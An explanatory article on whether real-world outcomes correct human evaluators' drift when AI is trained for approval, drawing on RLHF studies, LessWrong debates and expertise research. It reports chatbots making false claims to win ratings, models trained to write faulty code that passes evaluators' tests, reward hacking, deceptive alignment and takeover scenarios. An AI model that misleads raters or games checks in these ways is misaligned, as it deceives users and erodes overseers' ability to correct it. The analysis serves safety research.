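# Whether real-world outcomes keep human judgment accurate when AI is optimized for approval

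## What approval-driven drift is and what counts as an outcome

Much of modern AI depends on human approval. People called evaluators judge whether an AI system's answer, program or plan is good, and developers use those judgments to train the system, choose between versions of it, or decide whether to accept a particular piece of its work. Approval here means a favorable judgment made before anyone knows how the output will turn out. Approval-driven drift is a suspected side effect in which evaluators, after reading many outputs shaped by training to win approval, may lastingly shift their standards toward what those outputs look like and away from what is correct. Whether this happens may depend on real-world outcomes, such as whether a program crashes, a patient recovers or an investment loses money. These outcomes might keep human judgment accurate, or they might come too late, too rarely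 or too unclearly to make much difference.

A shopper who wants an 8K television might ask a store's chatbot which of three sets has that resolution. If the chatbot falsely names two, the shopper may be pleased, rate the conversation highly, buy one of them and discover at home that it isn't 8K. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this false claim from a chatbot in a simulated shop, where a language model played the customer. That chatbot was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation. A second chatbot, trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase, truthfully answered that none of the sets was 8K.

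The television is an easy case because the shopper quickly finds out that the advice was bad and knows where it came from. If she had asked which set would last longest, she might have waited ten years to find out, and she would never have learned how long the other two lasted.

### Training on approval

The best-known way to turn approval into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward, such as the score in a video game, and the system learns to collect more of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced that reward with human preferences. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A separate network, the reward model, learned to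 predict their picks. It gives each clip a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). The system then learned to earn high scores from the reward model, with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to language models at OpenAI. Their team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers for a model to imitate and then ranked the model's own outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward outputs with high predicted scores. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models also made up information about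 half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text. Training on approval can therefore also make a model somewhat more accurate.

Researchers have looked less closely at the evaluators. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing in mental health, cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no statistics on agreement between raters. Some developers replace the human raters with a language model, which is cheaper. But the model's ratings are a substitute for human comparisons, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that many of the original concerns remain.

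The general hazard is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Approval may track quality well enough while nobody optimizes for it, but less well once training selects for anything that raises approval.

### The suspected loop

Drift would need a chain of four steps, the last of which leads back to the first.

1. Developers reward a system for outputs that evaluators approve.
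2. The outputs become easier to approve. Some of this is real improvement, and some of it is more of whatever evaluators happen to respond to, such as a confident tone.
3. Evaluators read a great many of these outputs, at work and elsewhere, and their idea of good work moves toward them.
4. They rate the next system's outputs by the new standard, and developers train on those ratings.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Step 1 is just a description of RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence for step 2 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where people judged answers and programs under time limits. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. As for step 4, Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can continuously collect ratings and train on them. In their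 own project, though, most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so there had been little repetition.

Step 3 is the doubtful one, and it determines whether fresh ratings can correct errors. They can if the evaluators' standard stays the same. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, since people could mark down any odd behavior it had learned. But if the standard changes, people no longer mark the behavior down, and the fresh ratings carry the error into the next round.

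### Exploitation and drift

The worry that AI systems will end up misleading their evaluators conflates two processes. In one, training finds outputs that exploit a fixed weakness in the evaluators. In the other, the evaluators themselves change. Both raise the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a voter who perceives an answer as having quality q and accepts it if q reaches a threshold r. Exploitation raises q for wrong answers without changing the voter. Drift changes the voter, so that r falls, she scrutinizes answers less closely, or she starts to count something as quality that she used to ignore. She then accepts a wrong answer that she would have rejected a year earlier, even though the answer is the same.

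Exploitation can occur without a human judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a frozen reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. It trained smaller reward models on the frozen model's labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. With this method, the frozen judge's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from those of the original model (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The judge's score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Because the judge was frozen, none of the fall can come from a change in its standard.

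The frozen judge's scores did at least reflect the decline. The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study often missed it. On questions about long reading passages, with three minutes per question, their false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after one version of the RLHF training. The study's design cannot show that the evaluators' judgment drifted, although the paper describes the result as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice. Only the outputs differed between the two conditions.

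To detect drift, researchers have to compare people's judgments of the same outputs over time. They would save a set of outputs whose correctness they know, have people judge them, expose those people to approval-optimized work for some weeks or months, and then have them judge the saved set again. A higher false positive rate on the saved set means that the evaluators' standard has changed. If the rate rises only on new outputs, the standard has not changed, and either the outputs have become more convincing or, as is common, the tasks have become harder. All three changes can happen at once.

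The test needs a comparison group because people's judgments vary even without exposure to anything in particular. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate one unchanged research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that they would see it again. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, a change that chance could explain. A single researcher's rating would have had to shift by more than about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that the change was real.

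The saved outputs also need known answers, because a changed standard is not necessarily a worse one. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous AI answers, Chen and colleagues found that voters judged the same pairs of unchanged models more and more harshly between 2023 and 2024. If anything, this is the opposite of the leniency expected from the loop. But Arena votes have no answer key, so the harsher votes could mean that voters became more discerning or merely harder to please. Chen and colleagues recommend an experiment that would expose people to stronger or weaker AI and then have everyone rate the same saved answers, with a delayed follow-up because an effect that fades by the following week is not drift in the sense used here.

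In this literature, "drift" can also mean a change in the model's behavior, which can happen even if the evaluators never change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on the tendency of language models to agree with their users, uses the word this way.

### Outcome signals

An outcome signal is information about whether an output was right, based on what happened rather than on how the output looked. Its usefulness to an evaluator depends on four properties. Delay is how long after the judgment the signal arrives. Coverage is the share of judgments that ever receive a signal. It is often lopsided as well as low, since people mostly see outcomes for the things they accepted (selective feedback). Traceability is whether anyone can connect the outcome to the judgment that caused it, given the other factors involved. Independence is whether the signal is free of influence from the system being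 judged, since otherwise it will repeat that system's errors.

| | Delay | Coverage | Traceability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that must run | Seconds for a fault that a test triggers, perhaps months for a rare one | Any program that someone runs, but only on the inputs they try | High: a failing test points to the program and often to the line | High if other people wrote the tests, lower if the same model wrote both |
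| A drug | Weeks to years | Only drugs that someone gives to patients; rejected candidates leave little trace | Low for one patient, who might have recovered anyway; high in a trial with a comparison group | High for survival, lower where patients' or doctors' expectations color the result |
| A policy memo | Years, if the result ever becomes clear | Only advice that someone adopts | Low: the economy, the government and the public all change in the meantime | Often low, since the memo may itself propose the measure of success |

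A program's outcomes arrive quickly and can be traced to its code, but they may cover too few cases. In the programming half of their study, Wen and colleagues let evaluators run the code and write their own tests. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, whereas the full benchmark averaged 34 per problem. The researchers then trained a model to pass just the two simplest tests. It learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators saw real outcomes, since the programs ran and printed the right numbers, but these were too few and of the wrong sort. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked learning environment", as opposed to a kind one, for a setting where feedback does not match the cases a person must later judge.

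The difficulty with the drug is mostly traceability. A doctor who prescribes it and watches one patient improve learns almost nothing about whether it works, because she cannot see how that patient would have done without it. A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison, but it takes too much money and time to use for most everyday judgments. A trial is usually impossible for the policy memo, because there is only one country and one decade to observe. If the minister rejects the memo, the adviser who wrote it can go on believing that it would have worked.

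It is easy to overlook whether an outcome is independent of what the system said. When the shopper rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, she is rating her prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and much of the information behind that prediction came from the chatbot. Liang and colleagues' central argument is that basing ratings on users' expectations gives the system a reason to inflate them, and that basing ratings on outcomes removes this reason if the outcomes are independent of what the system said. They argue that this holds even for an imperfectly simulated outcome, as long as the simulator never sees the conversation. Real outcomes can still depend on the system in a subtler way. If the shopper's sense of a good picture has itself shifted, her satisfaction with the television at home is another approval and not much of a check on her first rating.

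An outcome must also reach the person whose judgment trains the AI. The shopper sees the television, but a contractor the developer pays to rate shopping advice never does. In RLHF, the raters are often not the people who live with the results. In those cases, even a prompt and unmistakable outcome doesn't change the raters' standard.

There is some reason to expect poor outcome signals on the tasks where developers rely on approval. When a reliable outcome is easy to obtain, a developer can train on it and has less need to ask for anyone's opinion. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks without a well-specified reward, where a person can recognize good behavior but may be unable to demonstrate it. Zhang and colleagues had scientists rate research ideas because carrying out every idea would take far too much time and money.

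### What feedback could correct

Even when a good signal arrives, "keeping judgment accurate" could mean several things. The shopper can return the television, which corrects one verdict. She can also trust this chatbot less, which is an improvement if her trust now fits the chatbot's accuracy, and an overreaction if she starts to ignore it on questions that it gets right. Or she can change how she judges, by asking for the specification sheet whenever a seller claims a feature. Only this last change corrects her standard, and only this one protects her when she shops for a different product with a chatbot she has never used.

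None of the three guarantees the others. A programmer whose test fails can give the error message to the model, get back code that works, and still be no better at spotting bad code. Researchers therefore have to measure each one differently. For a single verdict, they only need to ask the evaluator about the same item again after she has seen the outcome. For trust, they have to compare, over many items, how often people rely on a source with how often it is right. For the standard, they have to ask the evaluator to judge new items without seeing the outcomes, and count both the wrong outputs she accepts and the right ones she rejects, since a person who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

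The standard people judge by matters most for the training loop, because they rate new outputs whose consequences are not yet known. Ratings are also often blind. The voters on Chatbot Arena and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did not know which model they were judging, so they could not use what they had learned about a particular model's reliability. Correcting single verdicts can help training if developers delay the rating until the outcome is known, as Liang and colleagues did with simulated purchases. The model then learns from a better label, although the person who gave it may be just as easy to fool the next time.

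## Arguments that outcomes will correct judges, and arguments that they will not

Researchers have argued for years about the broader question of whether people can discover what is wrong with AI systems by trying them out and fixing whatever breaks. Much of the argument took place in essays and comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for AI safety research. The writers seldom distinguish between a judge whose standard has changed and a judge who faces more misleading work. They mainly disagree about how much people can learn about their mistakes from real-world outcomes, which matters in both cases.

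### Goals that are easy to measure

The pessimistic side of the debate draws heavily on the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which compares two ways of influencing a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages, see which one works and reuse it. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good, so they have to understand the question.

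Machine learning widens the gap between these two tasks. It searches a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it needs a score, preferably one that is available soon. People will therefore give AI systems stand-ins for what they want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. A system can reduce reports by preventing crimes or, in an example from a commenter on the essay, by making the report form longer.

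The commenter thought that people would quickly see through the long form, and that a system would need many rounds of such patching before it found a trick nobody noticed. Christiano also expects correction to work for a while, with people recognizing bad measures, replacing them with better ones and forbidding the worst abuses. But he expects these repairs to become too complicated for human reasoning. People would then hand the work to systems themselves produced by trial and error, and the repairs would again aim at something easy to measure. Most people might never agree that something had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well.

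All of this could happen without anyone's standards changing. AI systems would exploit a fixed weakness in human judgment across the economy, while people gradually lost the ability to make repairs. In the comments, Christiano added that a video of what the AI systems were doing might still look fine to human raters after things had gone badly wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for them to follow. If the raters' standards also drifted, they would become worse at judging even what they could see.

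Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened. In the same discussion, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### Problems that training hides

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth thinks this works well in most fields, but that it fails when people can't see what went wrong and so don't know what to fix.

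Wentworth's main example is a software executive who pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on his dashboard. They can earn it by fixing faults, but stopping the program from reporting them is easier. The dashboard then shows fewer errors while the faults remain, and the customers' experience probably gets worse over time. Wentworth argues that RLHF similarly removes some of an AI system's problems and makes the rest harder for raters to see. Nobody has to intend this, and the system doesn't have to be very capable, because training favors whatever raters tend to overlook. Later experiments, including the one by Wen and colleagues, support the claim that approval can rise without a matching gain in correctness.

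In this story, though, the customers know that the software is broken, and the executive could find out by asking them. To show that outcomes will also fail to correct judges, Wentworth needs cases where using the product doesn't reveal the problem, and he gives several. In one, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans, without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. In another, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, another tells him that the process is a ritual for seeing distant places, and he knows too little chemistry to tell which is right.

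Wentworth's historical case is leaded gasoline. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and a laboratory test would have confirmed that. The harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use. Wentworth also points out that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, so the product damaged some of the abilities people needed to notice the harm. This is the closest his essay comes to approval-driven drift, although the cause was a poison and not exposure to persuasive work. It is a less clear example of a missing signal than he suggests. A commenter objected that the inventors knew lead was harmful and went ahead for the money. If so, some of the information existed, and the people with the power to act on it had reasons to ignore it.

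Wentworth's essay also argues that safety researchers should concentrate on the possible worlds where trial and error can't make AI safe, because humanity will probably survive anyway in the worlds where it can. This is an argument about research priorities, not about how often feedback fails, so someone could accept it while believing that trial and error works in nearly all possible worlds.

### What engineers and customers notice

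Optimists can point to many cases in which people used a powerful new method and quickly found where it failed. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, posted by Grue_Slinky at the end of the 2010s, describes how the mathematician George Dantzig tried to plan his diet with the simplex algorithm, which he had invented in the 1940s to find the best solution to problems with linear constraints. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. A few rounds later, he gave up and ate sensibly. Grue_Slinky argues that people usually explore what a new tool can do, find its limits and stop there, without much harm along the way.

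Dantzig rejected the vinegar before drinking any, so he didn't need a bad outcome to correct him. He could do this because his idea of a meal hadn't changed and the error was absurd. The story is good evidence that a stable standard can correct a bad measure, but weak evidence about what happens when the standard itself is in doubt. A commenter on the critique raised another difference, which is that Dantzig could refuse his computer's advice, whereas AI systems increasingly act before anyone has looked at what they propose.

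Grue_Slinky also asked why, if Christiano was right, the effects weren't already visible. In reply, the commenter cited a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms had learned to raise clicks by changing users, because people with extreme views are more predictable. If true, this would be a real case of an optimizer changing the standards of the people whose reactions it is trained on. But the commenter relayed Russell's remark without any data, and noted that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, had answered that the company had changed this a while before. Grue_Slinky's objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now, at least against the idea that training on approval can mislead evaluators. There is much less evidence that such training changes their standards.

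Commerce should correct many errors without any special effort. Customers complain or leave, engineers record and fix faults, and companies pay testers to find problems before customers do. Wentworth himself describes these mechanisms and agrees that they will deal with problems people can easily notice. Another commenter under his essay went further, arguing that competition limits even organizations that are good at hiding their failures. A firm that gets bad enough loses revenue, its employees move to healthier firms, and the damage usually stops there. Citizens do something similar when they leave a badly run city or, as in East Germany in 1989, a badly run country.

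This is a strong argument, because it doesn't require most customers to be good judges. If one television buyer in twenty checks the resolution at home, returns the set and writes a review, the store has a reason to stop its chatbot from lying to the other nineteen. But some buyers must be able to tell. In a 2025 exchange under *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Harms, 2025), a respondent who is evidently Wentworth says market pressure works only if a substantial share of the people downstream can recognize the problem. In fields where they can't, he thinks, people mostly either make no progress or only appear to. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described the most likely dangerous future as one where very few humans understand the most important domains. Those domains would then lack the informed buyers that market pressure depends on.

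Competition can also reward the wrong objectives. In the discussion of AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano argued that firms and governments with easily measured objectives outperform others and so gain control of more of the world's resources. Ngo doubted that this pressure was strong, at least in politics, because politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising economic growth, even though growth is easy to measure and would presumably benefit them. Christiano replied that earning money, gaining users and surviving are also easy to measure, and that firms do pursue them. Both could be right about different institutions. A firm can't last long if it sells televisions on false claims about their resolution, but a consulting firm may do very well by giving strategic advice that clients like, whether or not it is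 sound.

### Feedback as a matter of degree

Several of Wentworth's critics complained that he treats trial and error as something that either works or doesn't, and one called his argument structurally invalid for this reason. Feedback might instead work to varying degrees, and humanity might survive if it works above some threshold. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If it fixes more than it hides, research on it could push the world over that threshold.

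Wentworth replied that he does expect one extreme or the other. He put the probability that trial and error fails to make human-level or superhuman AI safe close to 1. If he was wrong, he thought ordinary commercial testing would almost certainly be enough, so extra research on RLHF would matter only in a narrow range of cases in between. The critic found this confidence hard to justify, particularly from someone who relied on Christiano's argument, since Christiano draws much less pessimistic conclusions from it.

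Wentworth's reply may hold for a single all-or-nothing outcome such as human survival. It is less convincing for everyday judgments of code, medical advice and policy memos, where degrees matter. Another commenter observed that fields differ in how soon feedback arrives, how good it is and how often people can try again. Even in a field where all three are poor, people can still correct some of their mistakes.

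### Turning slow problems into quick tests

The amount of feedback in a field isn't fixed, either. People who can't wait for an outcome can often find a smaller question that has a quick answer. A commenter under Wentworth's essay gave the example of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Researchers have stated this problem in a form that lets one person propose a solution and another look for a counterexample, even though it sounds like a problem on which nobody could measure progress. Someone who appears to be Wentworth replied, agreeing that making hidden problems visible is one of the main approaches and saying that this is why interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is so valuable.

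Christiano holds a similar view, which he defended in a written debate with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022. Alfour argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has poor feedback because its central concepts are abstract. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, in small experiments before it became dangerous, and could measure whether their remedies worked. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. If that problem arises at all, he gave better than even odds that researchers could study it the same way.

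Christiano also pointed out that many proposed safety methods can be tested in parts. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand the internals of today's models. Alfour doubted that the results would carry over to the real world, where a system can store information outside itself, such as in notes on the internet. Tools built to read its internals would miss that information. Christiano replied that researchers could recreate that situation in the laboratory too.

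Christiano named some ways his own plan could fail. People might take a laboratory failure less seriously than a real one, and researchers might fit their methods too closely to human-level systems. If human evaluators train away every sign of dangerous behavior they can recognize, the remaining failures will appear only in systems too capable for them to judge. All the earlier tests would have come out well, for the same reason that Wentworth's dashboard did.

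In the 2025 exchange, the two sides disagree about what a test can reveal. Max Harms imagines a human-level AI called Yunna that has imperfectly learned to accept correction from people, and asks whether a very careful team could improve it step by step. He compares this to teaching algebra. A student who solves one equation might be cheating or following a memorized trick, but the teacher can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. Each success is some evidence of understanding. The respondent, evidently Wentworth, rejects the comparison. In his experience, people who measure something easy in order to learn about something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected. He argues that they are then as likely to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one, so they would do better to ignore the measurement.

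Neither of them gives data for this, and the respondent's claim seems too strong as a general rule. Doctors concerned about strokes can learn a good deal from blood pressure because researchers followed enough patients to connect the two. A quick test is only as good as the evidence linking it to the slow outcome, and for new AI systems people often have to guess at the link.

Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the team is aiming for. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He also mentions that Yunna might slowly change the values of the people around her, a possibility rarely raised in this literature. To guard against her philosophical arguments, he proposes having other software paraphrase them and then giving them to a panel of skeptical experts.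 He also suggests that researchers could work out what they want from her without talking to her directly. This would keep some of the judges independent of her, as long as they weren't using similar systems for everything else.

### A model of drift and correction

A small model can show how much turns on the strength of the feedback. The model is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from any of these writers. Let b be an evaluator's error, measured in points of undeserved approval. In each period, exposure to approval-optimized work adds d points to the error, and feedback removes a share r of the error that is already there:

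b(t+1) = b(t) + d − r·b(t)

The error stops changing when feedback removes as much as exposure adds. At that point r·b = d, so b = d/r. An evaluator who starts with no error has an error of (d/r)(1 − (1 − r)^t) after t periods. With d = 1, this gives:

| Share removed each period (r) | Error after 10 periods | Error after 100 periods | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 9.1 | 43.4 | 50 |
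| 0 | 10 | 100 | Nowhere: it grows without limit |

Feedback can therefore limit an error without removing it. The correction shrinks as the error shrinks, so the evaluator never gets back to zero error while the exposure continues. The limit can also be too high to help much. An evaluator whose error settles at 50 is better off than one who never stops drifting, but she is still a bad judge. Over the first ten periods, weak feedback makes little difference (the error reaches 9.1 rather than 10), so a short study could find drift and be unable to tell whether it would level off.

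The limit depends on both numbers. If AI developers release more persuasive systems and d doubles, the error settles at twice the level unless feedback improves too. Faster AI development does little to make the outcomes of a medical treatment or a change in the law appear sooner.

Delay makes the evaluator's error worse. If no outcome arrives for 20 periods, 20 points of error build up before the first correction. Suppose that she then learns the full size of her present error and removes half of it each period. Her error falls from 20 to 11, then to 6.5, and soon approaches 2. But delayed outcomes usually reflect an old error. If in each period she subtracts half of the error she had 20 periods earlier, she keeps correcting for mistakes she has already fixed. Her error peaks at 21.5, falls below zero in period 32 and then swings back and forth more and more widely. A negative error means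 that she rejects good work. With feedback this old, her error would settle only if she made much smaller corrections (r below about 0.08).

The model leaves out a good deal:

- The share r may depend on the size of the error. People notice 500 gallons of vinegar more easily than a little too much salt, so correction could become stronger as the error grows. This favors the optimists. On the other hand, an evaluator with a badly distorted standard may misread the outcome itself.
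- The drift d may depend on what feedback misses. Once a developer has trained away the errors that evaluators catch, the remaining ones are mostly errors that they don't catch. Wentworth's argument about hidden problems amounts to saying that r will fall over time for this reason.
- A standard has many parts. Someone can become too lenient toward a confident tone and too strict toward an honest admission of doubt, and an average would hide both.
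- Institutions can replace their evaluators. A new one may bring a fresh standard, or may have learned the job from AI output in the first place.
- The model has no point of no return. An error that would eventually settle at 50 is no comfort if an irreversible disaster happens at 30.

The last omission matters most to Christiano and Wentworth. A commenter under Wentworth's essay suggested that the real obstacle to trial and error is an irreversible catastrophe, whether AI develops quickly or slowly. People get a limited number of attempts, and the problem keeps changing as the systems become more capable. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people who have handed enough over to AI systems will eventually be unable to reverse the change. By then, almost everyone active in the world, counting AI systems loosely as people, will oppose reversing it.

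Christiano may now expect less time for corrections. According to a commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he recently put the probability of a slow takeoff at only 40%. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. The comment is a secondhand report of a conversation, so it is weak evidence.

### Whether correction carries over

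For ordinary judgment, the model's most important omission is that it covers only one field, while most people who judge AI output do so in several. A manager may ask the same assistant for a spreadsheet formula and for advice on reorganizing her department. She discovers errors in the formula within the hour but may never discover errors in the advice. If finding errors in formulas also makes her a better judge of advice, good feedback in a few fields could keep judgment accurate in many others. Otherwise, her standard could stay accurate for formulas while continuing to drift for advice.

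The model can be extended to two fields, one with outcomes and one without. Suppose d = 1 in both, r = 0.5 in the checked field, and a tenth of what the judge learns there carries over to the other. The result depends on what she learns. If she learns particular lessons, such as that the assistant miscounts leap years, and applies one in ten of them to her other work, each correction in the checked field reduces the unchecked error by a tenth as much. The checked error soon settles, with feedback removing one point each period. Only 0.1 points of that correction carry over, so the unchecked error grows by 0.9 points each period and reaches about 90 after 100 periods. It never levels off. Even if nine-tenths of each correction carried over, the unchecked error would still grow, though only to about 12 in the same time.

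Alternatively, she might learn a general habit, such as asking for the reasoning and checking one step of it herself. If the habit works a tenth as well on advice as on formulas, it removes a twentieth of the unchecked error each period, however large that error has become, and the unchecked error settles at 20. In the long run, weak carry-over of a habit reduces error more than strong carry-over of particular lessons, because the habit keeps removing a share of whatever error has built up in the unchecked field itself.

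Wentworth gives a reason to doubt that much carries over. Software engineers know that outsiders can't tell good engineers from bad ones, but they often fail to conclude that they can't judge practitioners of other professions either. He compares this to Gell-Mann amnesia, in which a reader sees that a newspaper gets everything wrong about a subject she knows, then turns the page and believes what it says about a subject she doesn't. These are familiar observations, not experiments. They concern whether people become more suspicious, and suspicion wouldn't help the manager much unless she also knew what to look for.

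Correction in one area could also improve the AI system's behavior in another. If the developer trains a model to stop bluffing about code, where tests expose the bluff, the model may also bluff less in its advice, and the manager would benefit without learning anything. Ngo and Christiano disagreed about a version of this argument. Ngo distinguished feedback that is quick and easy enough to collect for training from the slower, more thorough checks that people can make once a system is in use. He expected thousands of researchers to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system that had never trained on their findings would have had little chance to learn to fool them, so the findings would remain a fairly reliable check.

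Christiano thought the two kinds of feedback would be closer together. Developers will keep whichever training methods do well on the slow checks, which selects for systems that pass them. He asked Ngo to imagine systems trained on human evaluations made after one week and checked by evaluations made after a year, when people really care about how things look after a hundred years. He considered this case much better than the real one, but still saw a significant chance that a system would do well for the year and not for the century. The quick and slow checks are both human evaluations and differ mainly in how long the evaluators wait, so what a system learns from one could easily generalize to the other without generalizing to the outcome that neither measures.

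## Research on expertise: when feedback improves judgment

Christiano, Wentworth and their critics disagreed about how well people learn from outcomes, but none of them measured it. Psychologists have studied the question for decades in firefighters, nurses, weather forecasters, investors and other professionals. Most of their studies are older than today's language models, and they mainly concern how people first learn to judge well.

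### Regular environments and prompt feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports on several years of discussion between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree. Klein studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders, who he found usually considered only one plan. A commander recognized the situation from earlier fires, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed it if he saw a flaw. Kahneman came from a tradition that studied experts whose judgment failed, such as clinical psychologists who predicted less accurately than simple statistical formulas. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the two groups of experts differed mainly because they had learned under different conditions.

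Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires an environment where cues reliably go together with what happens next, a property they call validity. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. Public information is unlikely to show where a share price is going, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Skilled intuition also requires long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to become skilled eventually if both conditions are met.

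A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker bet often loses, but better players win more over many hands. The amount of practice needed for expertise also varies. A common estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, although Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, mention players who became grandmasters after about 3,000. They also warn that hours of easy practice stop helping, as when a tennis player only plays beginners.

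Nurses in neonatal intensive care worked under both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses could presumably learn them because they soon saw from each infant's condition whether they had been right.

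An environment can be regular without giving any one person usable feedback, as when a doctor can't tell from her own patients whether a drug works. Larrick and Feiler point out that people get around this by learning collectively. Medical students start with the results of thousands of studies, then practice applying them under supervision. An evaluator of AI output could likewise learn from errors that other people found, even if she never saw an outcome herself. But collective learning can also preserve mistakes, such as bloodletting, which doctors accepted for centuries.

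### Why confidence is a poor guide

In the 1950s, Kahneman used field tests and an interview to assess candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how he would do in training and combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He remained just as confident in his judgments of individual candidates, and later named this experience the illusion of validity.

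This is one man's recollection, but it doesn't fit well with the view that people only need better feedback. The person who made the judgments received clear feedback, but it was a statistic about many candidates, while his confidence came from the candidate in front of him.

Kahneman and Klein explain that people can't tell where an intuition came from, so a wrong one may feel exactly like a right one. They give the example of a bat and ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones got this wrong, although a line of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

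People's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together rather than how good it is, so weak evidence that repeats itself can make them very sure. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy grew as they read more of a case study. In later experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, one of which asked whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, people were 65 to 70 percent confident when they were right about half the time.

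A fluent AI answer that makes the same point in several ways supplies this kind of evidence. An evaluator therefore can't use her own confidence to judge whether her standard has moved. Examining the standard directly would also be hard, since skilled judges, like the nurses, are often unaware of the cues they use. She might not notice if she gradually gave more weight to tone and less to evidence.

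### Experience that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also be prompt, vivid and misleading. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for recognizing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, which he did without washing his hands between patients. He was infecting them, so when they developed typhoid, his diagnoses seemed correct.

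The outcomes were unmistakable and matched the physician's predictions every time, but he had caused them. An outcome signal therefore has to be independent of both the judge's actions and the system being judged. Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) adds that people in such environments can learn to be confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

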